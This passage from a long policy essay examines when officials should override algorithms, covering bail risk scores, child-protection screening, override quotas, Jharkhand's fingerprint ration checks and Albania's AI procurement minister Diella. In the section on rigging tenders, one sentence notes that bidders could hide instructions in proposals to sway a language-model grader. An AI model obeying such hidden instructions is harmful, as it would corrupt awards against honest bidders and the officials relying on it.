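A calculation from the published averages shows how a judge can do worse than chance. The court released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, the rate among the jailed 17% would have been only about 9%, so the judges were on balance jailing the safer people. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% changes it by about six points. The researchers point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. The number of incidents would still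 have risen, from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit misconduct.

At this stage, the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, so other goals probably do not explain the result. It hardly changed when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, or when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller gaps in how they treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so the judges who predicted badly were not giving up accuracy for racial equality.

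The judges' working conditions are a better reason for caution. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The overrides therefore rarely drew on anything a judge had learned by listening, which is much of what people hope to gain by keeping a human in charge. Before abolishing overrides, a city could try to improve them by holding longer hearings.

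### What the better judges did differently

The successful minority differed from the other judges in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records.

The report on each defendant included facts that did not count toward the risk score, such as a missing telephone number, an out-of-state address or a pretrial officer's warning that the person might be dangerous. The less accurate judges were much more likely than the others to jail people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people an officer had warned about, though those warnings did predict misconduct. At the same risk score, they set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while the more accurate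 judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more accurate ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

The less accurate judges became stricter after handling the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' release rate did not measurably change. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants.

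Letting only the good judges override would be difficult, because they are hard to identify. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted her results in the second fairly well, but the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably who was good. Experience, sex, party and legal training did not help to identify them either. Only police work did, as former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. It would be easier to give all judges regular feedback on the people they had released, as the researchers also suggest.

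Magistrates in Harris County, Texas, hear from both a prosecutor and a public defender before deciding, but Manchanda and colleagues argue that the magistrates already behave much like algorithms. After the researchers excluded cases that no simple rule could explain, a short decision tree reproduced at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting refusal would have been nearly as accurate.

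A tree fitted to one magistrate's decisions also predicted the others' badly, as expected given how often they disagreed on similar cases. To the extent that each magistrate follows a rule, the defendant cannot look it up and may not get much individual attention either.

### How far the result travels

However, a study led by Kosuke Imai and Jim Greiner found that an algorithm alone was worse than a judge at identifying who would reoffend and so needed cash bail (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The study covered a single judge's hearings between 2017 and 2019. The judge went against the algorithm's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and decisions made with its help were about as accurate as those made without it. This judge may belong to the skilled 10%, or that court's tool may have been weaker. Either way, a court can't assume that its own formula would beat its judges because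 another city's did.

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already had access to each defendant's predicted risk, and the calculation of that risk did not change. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised the share of these lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants just below the cut-off. Her explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime, so they risk less blame than judges who depart from it.

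Elections seem to affect judges in a similar way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and went back to normal soon after. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so public scrutiny may reduce how often judges override recommendations without improving the overrides they make.

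Overrides can also treat people with the same score unequally. In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less than white defendants from the same lenient recommendation, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed it less often. Her 2025 version no longer presents this among its results, so it deserves less weight than the main finding. In New York, the Data Collaborative for Justice found that in violent-felony cases where the city's tool recommended release, judges set bail for Black defendants at a rate 51% higher than for white defendants, according to the news site Hell Gate. If the cases were otherwise alike, following the tool would have removed that gap, though not any bias in the arrest records that such tools use to calculate risk.

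### When the score itself is wrong

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and use a statistical model's score to help decide which families to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of these workers.

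Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when a technical fault had made the score wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Presumably something in the call or the family's file did not fit the score. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 20% under the algorithm and 9% under the workers. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, since workers could also narrow it by investigating white families without good cause. De-Arteaga's result is stronger evidence for override because it concerns scores known to be wrong.

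These findings are compatible with the bail results. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city were overriding a score that worked about as well as its designers intended, so most overrides had more room to worsen a decision than to improve it. The Allegheny workers saw scores that were wrong for a reason they could detect. An official with a poor record over thousands of ordinary cases can still be useful when the system fails. This fits the calculation in the first section, which implies that the same reviewers do more good when the system makes more errors.

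But the official has to notice the fault. On the averages above, the mid-Atlantic judges did slightly worse than random selection, so their overrides might not have been worthwhile even if a fault had scrambled every score. If a fault instead recommended jail for everyone, any judge paying attention would see that something was wrong, although Angelova and colleagues' measure would not detect it because it holds the number of people in jail constant. Halting the system would then do more good than thousands of separate overrides, and people who regularly compare scores with cases are well placed to call for a halt.

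Laboratory experiments give less reason for confidence. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' risk. People who saw a risk score moved their predictions towards it, but they still predicted less accurately than the score alone and could not tell how accurate they or the score had been. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Workers in Allegheny did the opposite, perhaps because they had a phone call and a file to check the score against.

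Experienced staff are not always swayed by a score, however. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. These officers had essays and references to read, and nobody told them what to do at a given score. Kentucky's judges received an explicit recommendation, and it influenced them a great deal. An agency that wants its staff to catch faulty results should probably show them the prediction without a default decision attached, although they will then also follow it less when it is right.

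### Rationing overrides

As a compromise, an agency could allow each official a limited number of overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how an official should use them. Their example is a caseworker in homelessness services, where most households go to an emergency shelter and a few get a place in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more stability.

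In the model, two households arrive in each period and one place is free. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can see how much each would benefit, and she has reason to override the rule only if the other household would benefit more. The gain from overriding is then the difference between the two benefits. If the benefits are independent draws from the same distribution, the other household would benefit more half the time.

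The caseworker has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of periods, so using one now means not having it later. Let *W(n, k)* be the total gain she can expect from holding *k* overrides with *n* periods left. She should override only if today's gain is at least

W(n−1, k) − W(n−1, k−1)

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

As an invented example, suppose that each period is a week, and that each week there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing. Otherwise, it would gain either 2 or 10 extra months of stable housing, with equal probability. In the last week, the caseworker should use an override for any gain, so an override saved for that week gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 months on average. With two weeks and one override left, she should therefore save it if the gain is 2 months and use it if the gain is 10. Working backwards in this way gives the smallest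 gain that justifies an override for any number of weeks and overrides left.

| Weeks left | With one override | With two overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any gain | any gain |
| 2 | 3 months | any gain |
| 3 | 4.75 months | 1.25 months |

The paper's main theorem is that the size of the gains does not affect how often she overrides. If every gain were ten times larger, the value of waiting would be too, so each comparison would come out the same. But the distribution of gains does matter, because she has more reason to save overrides when a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest. Suppose that every worthwhile override gained exactly 6 months. With two weeks left and one override, she would use it at the first opportunity, which has a 50% chance of coming in the first week. Now suppose that nine in ten gained 2 months and one in ten gained 42. The average is still 6, but she would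 override in the first week only 5% of the time.

Baseball players seem to ration their challenges by similar logic, but a team keeps any challenge that succeeds. A bail court could not copy this rule, because it learns only months later, if ever, whether an override was right.

Pokharel and colleagues compare their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. They inferred the standing rule by fitting decision trees to past assignments, and counted assignments that deviated from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out and freed places. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The model predicts that overrides will be used early when the gains from them are fairly uniform, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.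 The data are consistent with rationing, but they do not show that caseworkers chose the right cases.

The model assumes that the caseworker sees exactly how much each person would gain. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did not have that ability. A quota would have limited the damage they did, but it would not have directed their remaining overrides to the defendants who needed them. The model also assumes that the place should go to whoever benefits most, whereas the default rule gives it to whoever is worst off. An agency may have chosen to put the worst off first, in which case a caseworker who overrides the rule is changing the policy rather than correcting a mistake.

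Quotas are also unfair in a way that unlimited overrides are not, because one claimant's outcome can depend on other people's cases. Ruth, the claimant with two paydays in March, would lose her rent money if she reached a caseworker who had used her last override that morning. A fault affecting hundreds of claimants at once would use up the quota just when overrides were most useful. An agency could reduce both problems by not counting corrections of plain data errors towards the quota, provided it could stop officials from mislabelling other overrides as corrections.

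### What accuracy leaves out

All of these comparisons judge decisions by how well they predict missed hearings or new arrests, which are not quite what a court cares about. Someone who misses a hearing because the bus was late counts the same as someone who has fled the state. A new arrest shows that police suspected a crime, and people in heavily policed areas are more likely to have one on record. Jail also harms defendants. Studies that Albright cites found that detention before trial affects whether a defendant is later convicted, and a person who waits in jail for months may lose a job even if acquitted.

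Outside bail hearings, judges often have a legal duty to weigh more than risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia after the state introduced risk scores. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, they found that higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and public safety did not improve as hoped. That leniency would be a mistake if prediction were the only aim, but many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, even though it also makes another offence more likely. A judge who shares this view is weighing blame, which the score was never meant to measure.

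Better prediction also cannot determine how many people to jail. Angelova and colleagues took each judge's release rate as given, and these rates ranged from just above 70% to more than 95%. For a defendant near the margin, the choice of judge could easily matter more than anything in the file. Automatically enforcing a single cut-off would stop the outcome from depending on the judge, but whoever set the cut-off would decide how much risk justifies jail for every defendant in the city.

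## India's food rations: biometric checks, corruption and wrongful exclusion

One argument for rigid rules is that officials can't sell favours if they have no discretion. The best test of this comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where the government required a fingerprint scan to buy subsidised grain in order to stop shopkeepers from stealing it. The state let three economists randomise the order in which areas received the scanners. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption fell over the course of the reforms, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

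### How dealers diverted grain

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised food through more than 527,000 licensed shops. It covers about 800 million people, most of whom may buy 5 kg of grain a month at 10–20% of the market price. In Jharkhand, each household had a ration card for one particular shop. The average household's full ration was worth 595 rupees a month more than it cost, or 14% of the national poverty line for a rural family of that size.

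The shop's owner, known as the dealer, can sell the same grain on the open market for at least five times the ration price. He can keep the ration of a "ghost", a household that exists only on the government's list. He can also send a real cardholder away with nothing and record in his ledger that she collected her ration, or hand over 18 kg and record 20. Before 2016 he ran little risk. The state rarely audited the ledgers, and every month it sent each shop enough grain for all its cardholders, however much the dealer had handed out the month before. Formal complaint channels existed, but few people used them.

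Even so, theft had already fallen substantially. In a 2020 article on the website Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues cite estimates that 80–85% of Jharkhand's grain went missing between 2001 and 2008. By early 2017 the share was about 20%. They credit public awareness of entitlements, wider coverage, social audits and computerised records, and point out that many of these reforms reduced both theft and exclusion, so they did not require a trade-off between the two.

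### The fingerprint rule

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, has given 12-digit numbers to more than 1.24 billion people and stores their fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. From August 2016, ration dealers in Jharkhand received electronic sales devices with a fingerprint scanner. The dealer types in a ration card number, and the screen lists the household members whose Aadhaar numbers are linked to that card. The dealer selects the customer from the list, the customer puts a finger on the scanner, and the device checks the print against the central database. If the prints match, the screen shows how much the household may still buy, and the dealer enters the amount he hands over.

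The software estimates whether two fingerprints match, but the rule applied to its result is fixed, and nobody at the shop can change it. On paper, there were some exceptions. After three failed scans, a cardholder could ask for a one-time password by text message. A household that missed one month's ration could collect it the next month, but no later. In the 15% of shops with the worst connections, the devices stored fingerprints for later instead of checking them on the spot.

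The password was useless to anyone without a phone, and rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections per 100 people. Households with no linked Aadhaar number couldn't use it either, because none of their members appeared on the screen. Muralidharan and colleagues say that dealers had no effective way to override the device by hand.

However, the dealer still controlled the grain. Drèze and colleagues give the example of Olasi, a widow living alone whose fingerprints fail the biometric check, perhaps because her fingers are rough. As long as the state kept sending her ration to the shop, the dealer could give it to her off the record without losing anything himself. The official system had no override, so she depended on his willingness to bypass it.

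### Authentication alone did not reduce theft

For the experiment, the state introduced scanners early in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts and delayed them in another 45 until April and May 2017. The sub-districts averaged 96,000 people. They were in ten districts that the researchers had chosen at random from a group of 17 with 15.1 million beneficiaries in total, so the results should hold for all 17.

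Muralidharan and colleagues compared the state's records of what it sent to nearly 9,000 shops with what a sample of almost 4,000 households said they had received. *Leakage* is the difference between the value sent and the value received, with goods valued at the market price minus the ration price. Without the household survey, they could not have told whether a fall in government spending came from less theft or from people not getting their rations.

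From January to March 2017, in the areas that did not yet have scanners, the state sent goods worth 579 rupees per card each month and households received goods worth 463 rupees, a leakage of 20%. At most 3% of the cards belonged to "ghosts", households that did not exist. In any given month 15% of households received nothing, and nearly all of these were real families who wanted their grain. Households that received anything got 94% of their entitlement on average.

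So most of the theft seems to have involved false records about real people, which a fingerprint check ought to make harder. Yet leakage was 14 rupees higher in the areas with scanners, a difference small enough to be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7% of the value sent to a rise of 6.6%, which rules out any large reduction. This is probably because a dealer who could no longer record a false sale still received a full delivery the following month. His electronic records showed a growing stock of unsold grain, but nobody yet asked him to produce it.

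The average household received about as much as before, but the share receiving nothing rose by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, which is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If the effect was the same in the districts outside the experiment, nearly 300,000 people lost their rations. The evidence is firmer for the 23% of households that had no linked Aadhaar number shortly before the rollout. The value they received fell by 49 rupees from 390, and their chance of receiving anything in a given month fell by 10 points from 85%. That 10-point fall is equivalent to 2.3 points across all households, almost the whole increase in exclusion. These households were also poorer and less educated.

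People who kept their rations had more trouble collecting them. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month, and the cost of collection, including the value of people's time, rose by 17%. The effects were no worse in places with a weak phone signal, although many critics had expected connectivity to be the main problem.

### Cutting deliveries to match the records

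In July 2017 the state began *reconciliation*, which meant subtracting the rice and wheat a dealer should still have in stock from his next delivery. Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 100 sacks a month, and for eight months the dealer has recorded sales of only 85. According to the records he has 120 sacks left over, so the state sends him nothing and expects him to serve everyone from his stock. If he again hands out 85, he should have 35 left, so the state sends 65 the next month. From the third month on, it sends 85 a month. Customers notice nothing if the 120 sacks are there, but if he has sold them, the shop is empty in the first month.

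Many dealers had sold at least part of the grain their records showed as still in stock. The state counted everything since the day a shop began using the scanner, so dealers who had used it longer had more to account for. Shops in the early areas had about eleven months of records, showing 7.7 tonnes of unsold grain on average, while shops in the later areas had two months of records, showing 3.3 tonnes.

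Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so Muralidharan and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare against and used the trend over the previous six months instead. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar drop, so a general supply disruption is unlikely to be the cause. The table gives the estimated changes per ration card per month. Those marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

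| | Authentication alone, January–March 2017 | First month of reconciliation, areas with two months of records | First month of reconciliation, areas with eleven months of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value sent by the state | +12 rupees | −92 rupees | −182 rupees |
| Value received by households | −1 rupee* | −20 rupees | −62 rupees |
| Leakage | +14 rupees* | −72 rupees | −121 rupees |
| Households receiving nothing | +2.4 points | +4.3 points | +13 points |

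The loss to households was very uneven. Before reconciliation, a household that received anything got rice and wheat worth roughly 480 rupees a month. If 13 households in 100 lost all of that, the average loss would be about 62 rupees, which matches the estimate for the areas with eleven months of records. So most families there probably received about as much as before, while a minority got no grain that month.

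The researchers do not break these losses down by whether a household had a linked number. But by October 2016 fewer than 6% of the cards in the early areas remained unlinked, so more than half of the households newly left with nothing in July 2017 must have had a linked card. They had met the identity requirement and still lost their food because the program was penalising the dealer, who passed the penalty on to them.

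An estimated 1.2 to 1.7 million additional people received nothing in July, depending on when the scanners reached the districts outside the experiment. Adding the 300,000 people who lost their rations under authentication alone gives the figure of 1.5 to 2 million.

Reconciliation also gave Olasi's dealer a reason to end their informal arrangement. Once the state deducted every unrecorded sale from his stock, giving her rice without a scan would leave him short the following month. Drèze and colleagues expect that he would stop giving it to her.

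Dealers also found ways around the electronic records. A scanner can confirm that a cardholder was present but not how much rice she received, and households reported receiving less than the amounts they had confirmed with their fingerprints. Cardholders had a reason to go along with this, because under reconciliation a larger recorded sale meant a larger delivery the next month, which they and the dealer could divide. Some dealers also told people that a scan had failed when it had succeeded, which gave them an excuse to send people away.

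Dealers and cardholders both complained, and officials granted dealers so many exemptions that by the fourth month the state was barely enforcing the policy. It suspended reconciliation in November 2017 and brought it back in August 2018, after the surveys had ended. The state had a halt, in the sense used for Ruth's agency, but used it only after four months of reduced rations.

### Did corruption fall?

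Drèze and colleagues surveyed 890 households in June 2017 and described the fingerprint requirement as "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues accept that their results for authentication alone fit that description. The dispute is about how they presented the reform as a whole. Muralidharan wrote on Twitter that requiring Aadhaar had led to a "considerable reduction in leakage", and attached a title page with the words "experimental evidence from India". Drèze and colleagues object that the randomised experiment showed no reduction. The reduction appears only in the before-and-after comparison for reconciliation.

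They also question whether that reduction meant less stealing. Leakage in July is the value sent in July minus the value households received in July. If a dealer serves July's customers with grain he kept back in March, July's leakage falls even though he has not changed his habits. They call this a temporary recovery of past losses, and the estimates fit that account. In the areas with eleven months of records, leakage was 121 rupees below trend in the first month and then rose by about 51 rupees a month, reaching about 32 rupees above trend in the fourth. Households were still receiving about 23 rupees less than trend that month. These fourth-month figures are approximate because the model fits a straight line to the four months.

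In a reply defending their interpretation, Muralidharan and colleagues argued mainly that authentication was a step towards reconciliation, so it makes little sense to judge it alone. Dealers apparently expected the later step to hurt them. Those who got scanners early reported 18% lower profits and expected the bribe for a new dealer's licence to be 72% lower, although only a third of dealers answered the question about bribes. If people pay for a licence mainly because of what it lets them steal, the expected fall in the bribe is a useful measure of how much theft dealers thought the records would prevent.

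Drèze and colleagues answer that the original research plan did not mention reconciliation, and that the plan for studying it dates from April 2018, after the surveys were finished. Muralidharan and colleagues say they filed that plan before analysing the later surveys or receiving the delivery records, which limits how far they could have fitted it to the results. Both sides agree that reconciliation needs reliable sales records and that these need not come from fingerprints. Drèze and colleagues think smartcards would have been a simpler way to produce them.

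The experiment is good evidence that the fingerprint rule alone did not reduce theft, so Drèze and colleagues are right on that narrow question. But the recovery during reconciliation was real money, even if it came from old stock. The system's long-run effect on theft is unknown because the surveys ended before the state reintroduced it.

### Whether a better transition would have avoided the harm

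Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the harm to how the state managed the transition. It made the scan compulsory within months, with no working override for households whose numbers were not yet linked. Then, in a single month, it held dealers across the whole state responsible for grain that many had already sold.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the state had ignored old stock. They could do this because chance had decided which shops had eleven months of records and which had two. Households lost more where the recorded stock was larger. Extending that relationship to a shop with no recorded stock gives an estimated *gain* to households of 7 rupees a month, with a standard error of 13, so the effect could be zero or a small loss. In the 2021 version of the paper, they estimated that such a "clean slate" would have cut leakage by 77%. They acknowledge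 that this involves some extrapolation, and Drèze and colleagues call the exercise very speculative. However, 15% of shops had recorded stock of less than a tenth of one month's ration, so the data do include shops close to a clean slate.

The same economists had earlier studied biometric smartcards for welfare payments in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Officials introduced the cards over several years and let staff pay people by hand when authentication failed. After two years, fewer than half of payments went through the biometric check. Leakage still fell, beneficiaries came to no harm, and 93% of those surveyed approved of the cards, compared with 44% for the scanners in Jharkhand.

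This is important evidence against the view that any override allows corruption to return, but the cases differ in other ways. Much of the theft in Andhra Pradesh involved ghosts and people who had not done the work they were paid for, which identity checks are well suited to catching. Ghosts were rare in Jharkhand. Andhra Pradesh also passed the savings on to beneficiaries. The comparison shows that a biometric system with generous overrides can reduce theft, but it cannot separate the effect of the overrides from that of the slower rollout.

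In September 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed governments to require Aadhaar for social programmes. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, the ruling explicitly required overrides to prevent exclusion. How much this requirement helps depends on what happens at the counter, as the one-time password in Jharkhand had already shown. Aadhaar can now also match people by face, which might help someone with fingers like Olasi's. It would not help a household that has no linked number or whose dealer has no grain left.

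### Cancelled cards and reported hunger deaths

Officials cancelled the ration cards of some households that had no linked number, so these households lost more than a month's ration. On 27 March 2017 Jharkhand's most senior civil servant announced that every unlinked card would become void on 5 April, and the government later listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. In the ten districts of the experiment, officials deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, or 6% of the total, three times the proportion they had deleted in the previous two years. Muralidharan and colleagues found that officials deleted 36% of unlinked cards, compared with 2% of linked ones, and that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households. Some of those households may not have been eligible, but Drèze and colleagues believe they were a small minority, because most rural families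 in the state qualify. They add that officials neither warned the families nor explained the cancellations.

One of the families was Santoshi Kumari's. She died on 28 September 2017, aged 11. Drèze and colleagues write that she died after prolonged hunger, while state officials blamed malaria. The cancellation of the family's card is better established than the cause of her death. Even if hunger killed her, the failure was the cancelled card, not a rejected fingerprint at the shop, which matters when people cite her death as evidence against biometric checks.

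The experiment cannot show whether the reforms caused deaths. It found no significant change in two standard measures of household diet in March 2017, but that was before the first month of reconciliation, and averages across a few thousand households could easily miss severe hunger in a small number of families.

### The price of the theft prevented

In the areas with eleven months of records, reconciliation reduced the value of the food the state sent out by an average of 86 rupees per card per month over the four months. About 51% of that reduction came from lower leakage and 49% from households receiving less, so cardholders lost almost a rupee's worth of food for each rupee of leakage prevented or recovered. In the areas with two months of records, the split was 66% to 34%. Authentication alone did not measurably reduce leakage, so the people it excluded lost their rations without any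 measurable saving, unless the later savings from reconciliation are credited to authentication.

Adding up rupees also understates the harm. The state kept the savings instead of using them to improve rations, and going without grain for a month is much worse for a family than losing illegal income is for a dealer. The first section used *c* to measure how much worse one kind of error is than the other. On that weighting, even the two-to-one exchange is a bad one if a rupee of food matters more than twice as much to a poor household as a recovered rupee does to the state, which is very probably true for a family that gets nothing from the ration shop that month.

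## Albania's AI minister: taking officials out of public tenders

Jharkhand automated the check on who was collecting a ration but left the grain with the dealer. Albania's government announced a more ambitious plan, to have software choose the winners of state contracts. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave ministerial rank to an AI system called Diella. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, quotes his promise that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible".

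A year later, officials had barely finished writing the project's technical specifications, and nobody has published an evaluation of any tender that Diella decided. The case therefore cannot show whether automated awards reduce corruption. But prosecutors have accused the heads of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, and a witness has described in detail how they allegedly did it. His account makes it possible to ask which of those methods an automated evaluator would have stopped.

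### What Rama promised

In a public tender, a government body announces what it wants to buy, companies submit bids, and officials pick the winner. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants it to reduce corruption first. In November 2025, EU officials found some progress but said corruption was still widespread in vulnerable sectors, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*.

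Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and runs it. The chatbot uses a large language model, a machine-learning system trained on huge amounts of text, and appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that the new minister would oversee all procurement contracts and be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. anticor.world (2025) took this to mean that it would choose the winner of every public tender.

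Rama made the bribery argument from the first section and extended it to family ties. He calls Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is hard because everybody knows somebody. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes him as saying that technology "has no friends", does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals. The point about reprisals is underrated, because even an honest official may give in to threats.

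He could also point to the e-Albania website. In a speech reported in 24 Ore's *Rama*, he said that Albanians once had to queue and pay a bribe for a birth certificate and now get it free with a click. But birth certificates are easier to automate than tenders, because each request has only one correct answer and granting it takes nothing from anyone else. In a tender, companies compete for one contract, and somebody first has to decide what makes one bid better than another.

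Rama has been less clear about who makes the final decision. Digi24 also quotes him as saying that the government is delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. If so, an official can still override the system's result, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of tenders completely free of corruption.

Progress has been slow under either version. Shehu wrote that in February 2026 Diella was technically still a chatbot, and that there was no public evidence it could make decisions by itself. In March Rama said AI modernisation of procurement should be complete in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) reported in September that Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's procurement agency, had told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development".

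### How people rig a tender

Suppose a town wants to buy laptops for its schools. Before companies can bid, an official has to write the *specification*, which sets out what the town wants and how it will compare the offers. She can require a feature that only one company's laptop has, or set a deadline that only a company with advance warning can meet. For this reason, *Minikontrata 1*, an entry on the contract-monitoring site Open Procurement Albania, treats a tender with a single bidder as a warning sign. Albanian law allows such tenders, but the site says they often have criteria and deadlines that obviously favour one company.

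She can also rig the result by choosing how to weight the criteria. In this invented example, bids earn up to 100 points for price and warranty together. The cheapest bid gets all the price points, and a bid that costs 25% more gets four-fifths of them. The longest warranty gets all the warranty points, and shorter ones get a proportional share.

| | Price | Warranty | Total if price is worth 80 points | Total if price is worth 70 points |
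|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | €100,000 | 2 years | 88 | 82 |
| Company B | €125,000 | 5 years | 84 | 86 |

Company A wins whenever price is worth more than 75 points. An official who roughly knows what both companies will offer can therefore give the contract to Company B by making price worth 70. Proving that she did anything wrong is hard, because a long warranty may be worth the money. Software that adds up the points correctly will still give the contract to Company B.

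The next stage is *eligibility*, when officials check that each bidder meets conditions such as a minimum turnover or a particular certificate. An automated check could do a lot of good here by preventing officials from overlooking a missing document from a friend's company or inventing a fault in a rival's. But the software would also enforce a condition written only to keep rivals out.

An automated evaluator should help most with *scoring*. Human evaluators can give a favoured bid high marks for "quality", and a fixed formula for measurable features removes that opportunity. Software can also check bids for shared phrases or identical mistakes, which suggest that one company wrote several of them to make the competition look real. Automated scoring is less reliable if a language model has to grade written proposals. Bidders would learn to write for the model, perhaps hiding instructions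 to it in their documents, and a losing company could not calculate its own mark.

A company that loses unfairly can make a *complaint* to a review body. To protect a rigged award, someone may bribe the reviewers, delay them until the work is finished, or frighten the company into withdrawing. Software could automatically freeze the contract until the reviewers decide, but it could not protect anyone from threats. Another rigid rule, requiring reviewers to finish every case even if the company withdraws, might help more because a threat would then achieve much less.

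### What prosecutors say happened at AKSHI

In December 2025 a court put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports these accusations, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. A court has frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. By August 2026 the prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners, but had not indicted anyone.

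These accusations have not been tested at trial. The tenders under suspicion did not include the development of Diella, and El País found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to commit irregularities. The distinction matters because, as Tirana Times reported, pro-Kremlin outlets had spread false stories about Diella for weeks before prosecutors announced the real investigation.

The most detailed account comes from Emirton Suli, an official who told prosecutors he had headed the procurement unit in one of the suspect tenders. According to Vox News' *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK* (2026), he said a former deputy head of AKSHI sent finished tender documents from an anonymous email address and the staff responsible approved them unchanged. Suli suspected that private companies had written them. He also said the deputy had required bidders to hold a particular certificate in order to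 shut out competitors, and that the requirement stayed because the companies on good terms with AKSHI all had one.

Suli said the deputy also chose which companies to invite. In 99% of cases their replies arrived together in one envelope, so Suli suspected that a single company had written them all. AKSHI did not publish its secret procedures, which he said made them easier to manipulate.

If Suli is right, most of the rigging took place before anybody scored a bid. An automated evaluator would have received a specification written for one company and bids from companies that had agreed on the winner, and it would have correctly given that company the most points. It might have flagged the similarities between the bids, an advantage over staff who are afraid to mention them, but somebody would still have had to act on the warning.

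In the gravest allegation, prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, IntelliNews reported. If they are right, whoever did this evidently thought the appeals might succeed. That suggests that the review body still had some power to correct a rigged award, and that bidders may need physical protection more than a better scoring system.

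Supporters of Diella can read the same allegations as an argument for more automation. Every method Suli describes depended on an official's discretion, and a program that drew up specifications from published templates would have made it harder to require an unnecessary certificate. The anti-corruption scholar Andi Hoxhaj, quoted in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, thinks the idea is worth exploring if it can help Albania reduce corruption. Rama's government has since moved in this direction. Its new centralised procurement model will use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to gather documents for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

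### Corruption by those who control the system

A briber can pay the people who maintain a program. Under the new Albanian model, anyone who can edit the virtual files could delete a rival's certificate. If a program also wrote the specifications, whoever maintained its templates could add requirements that favor one company.

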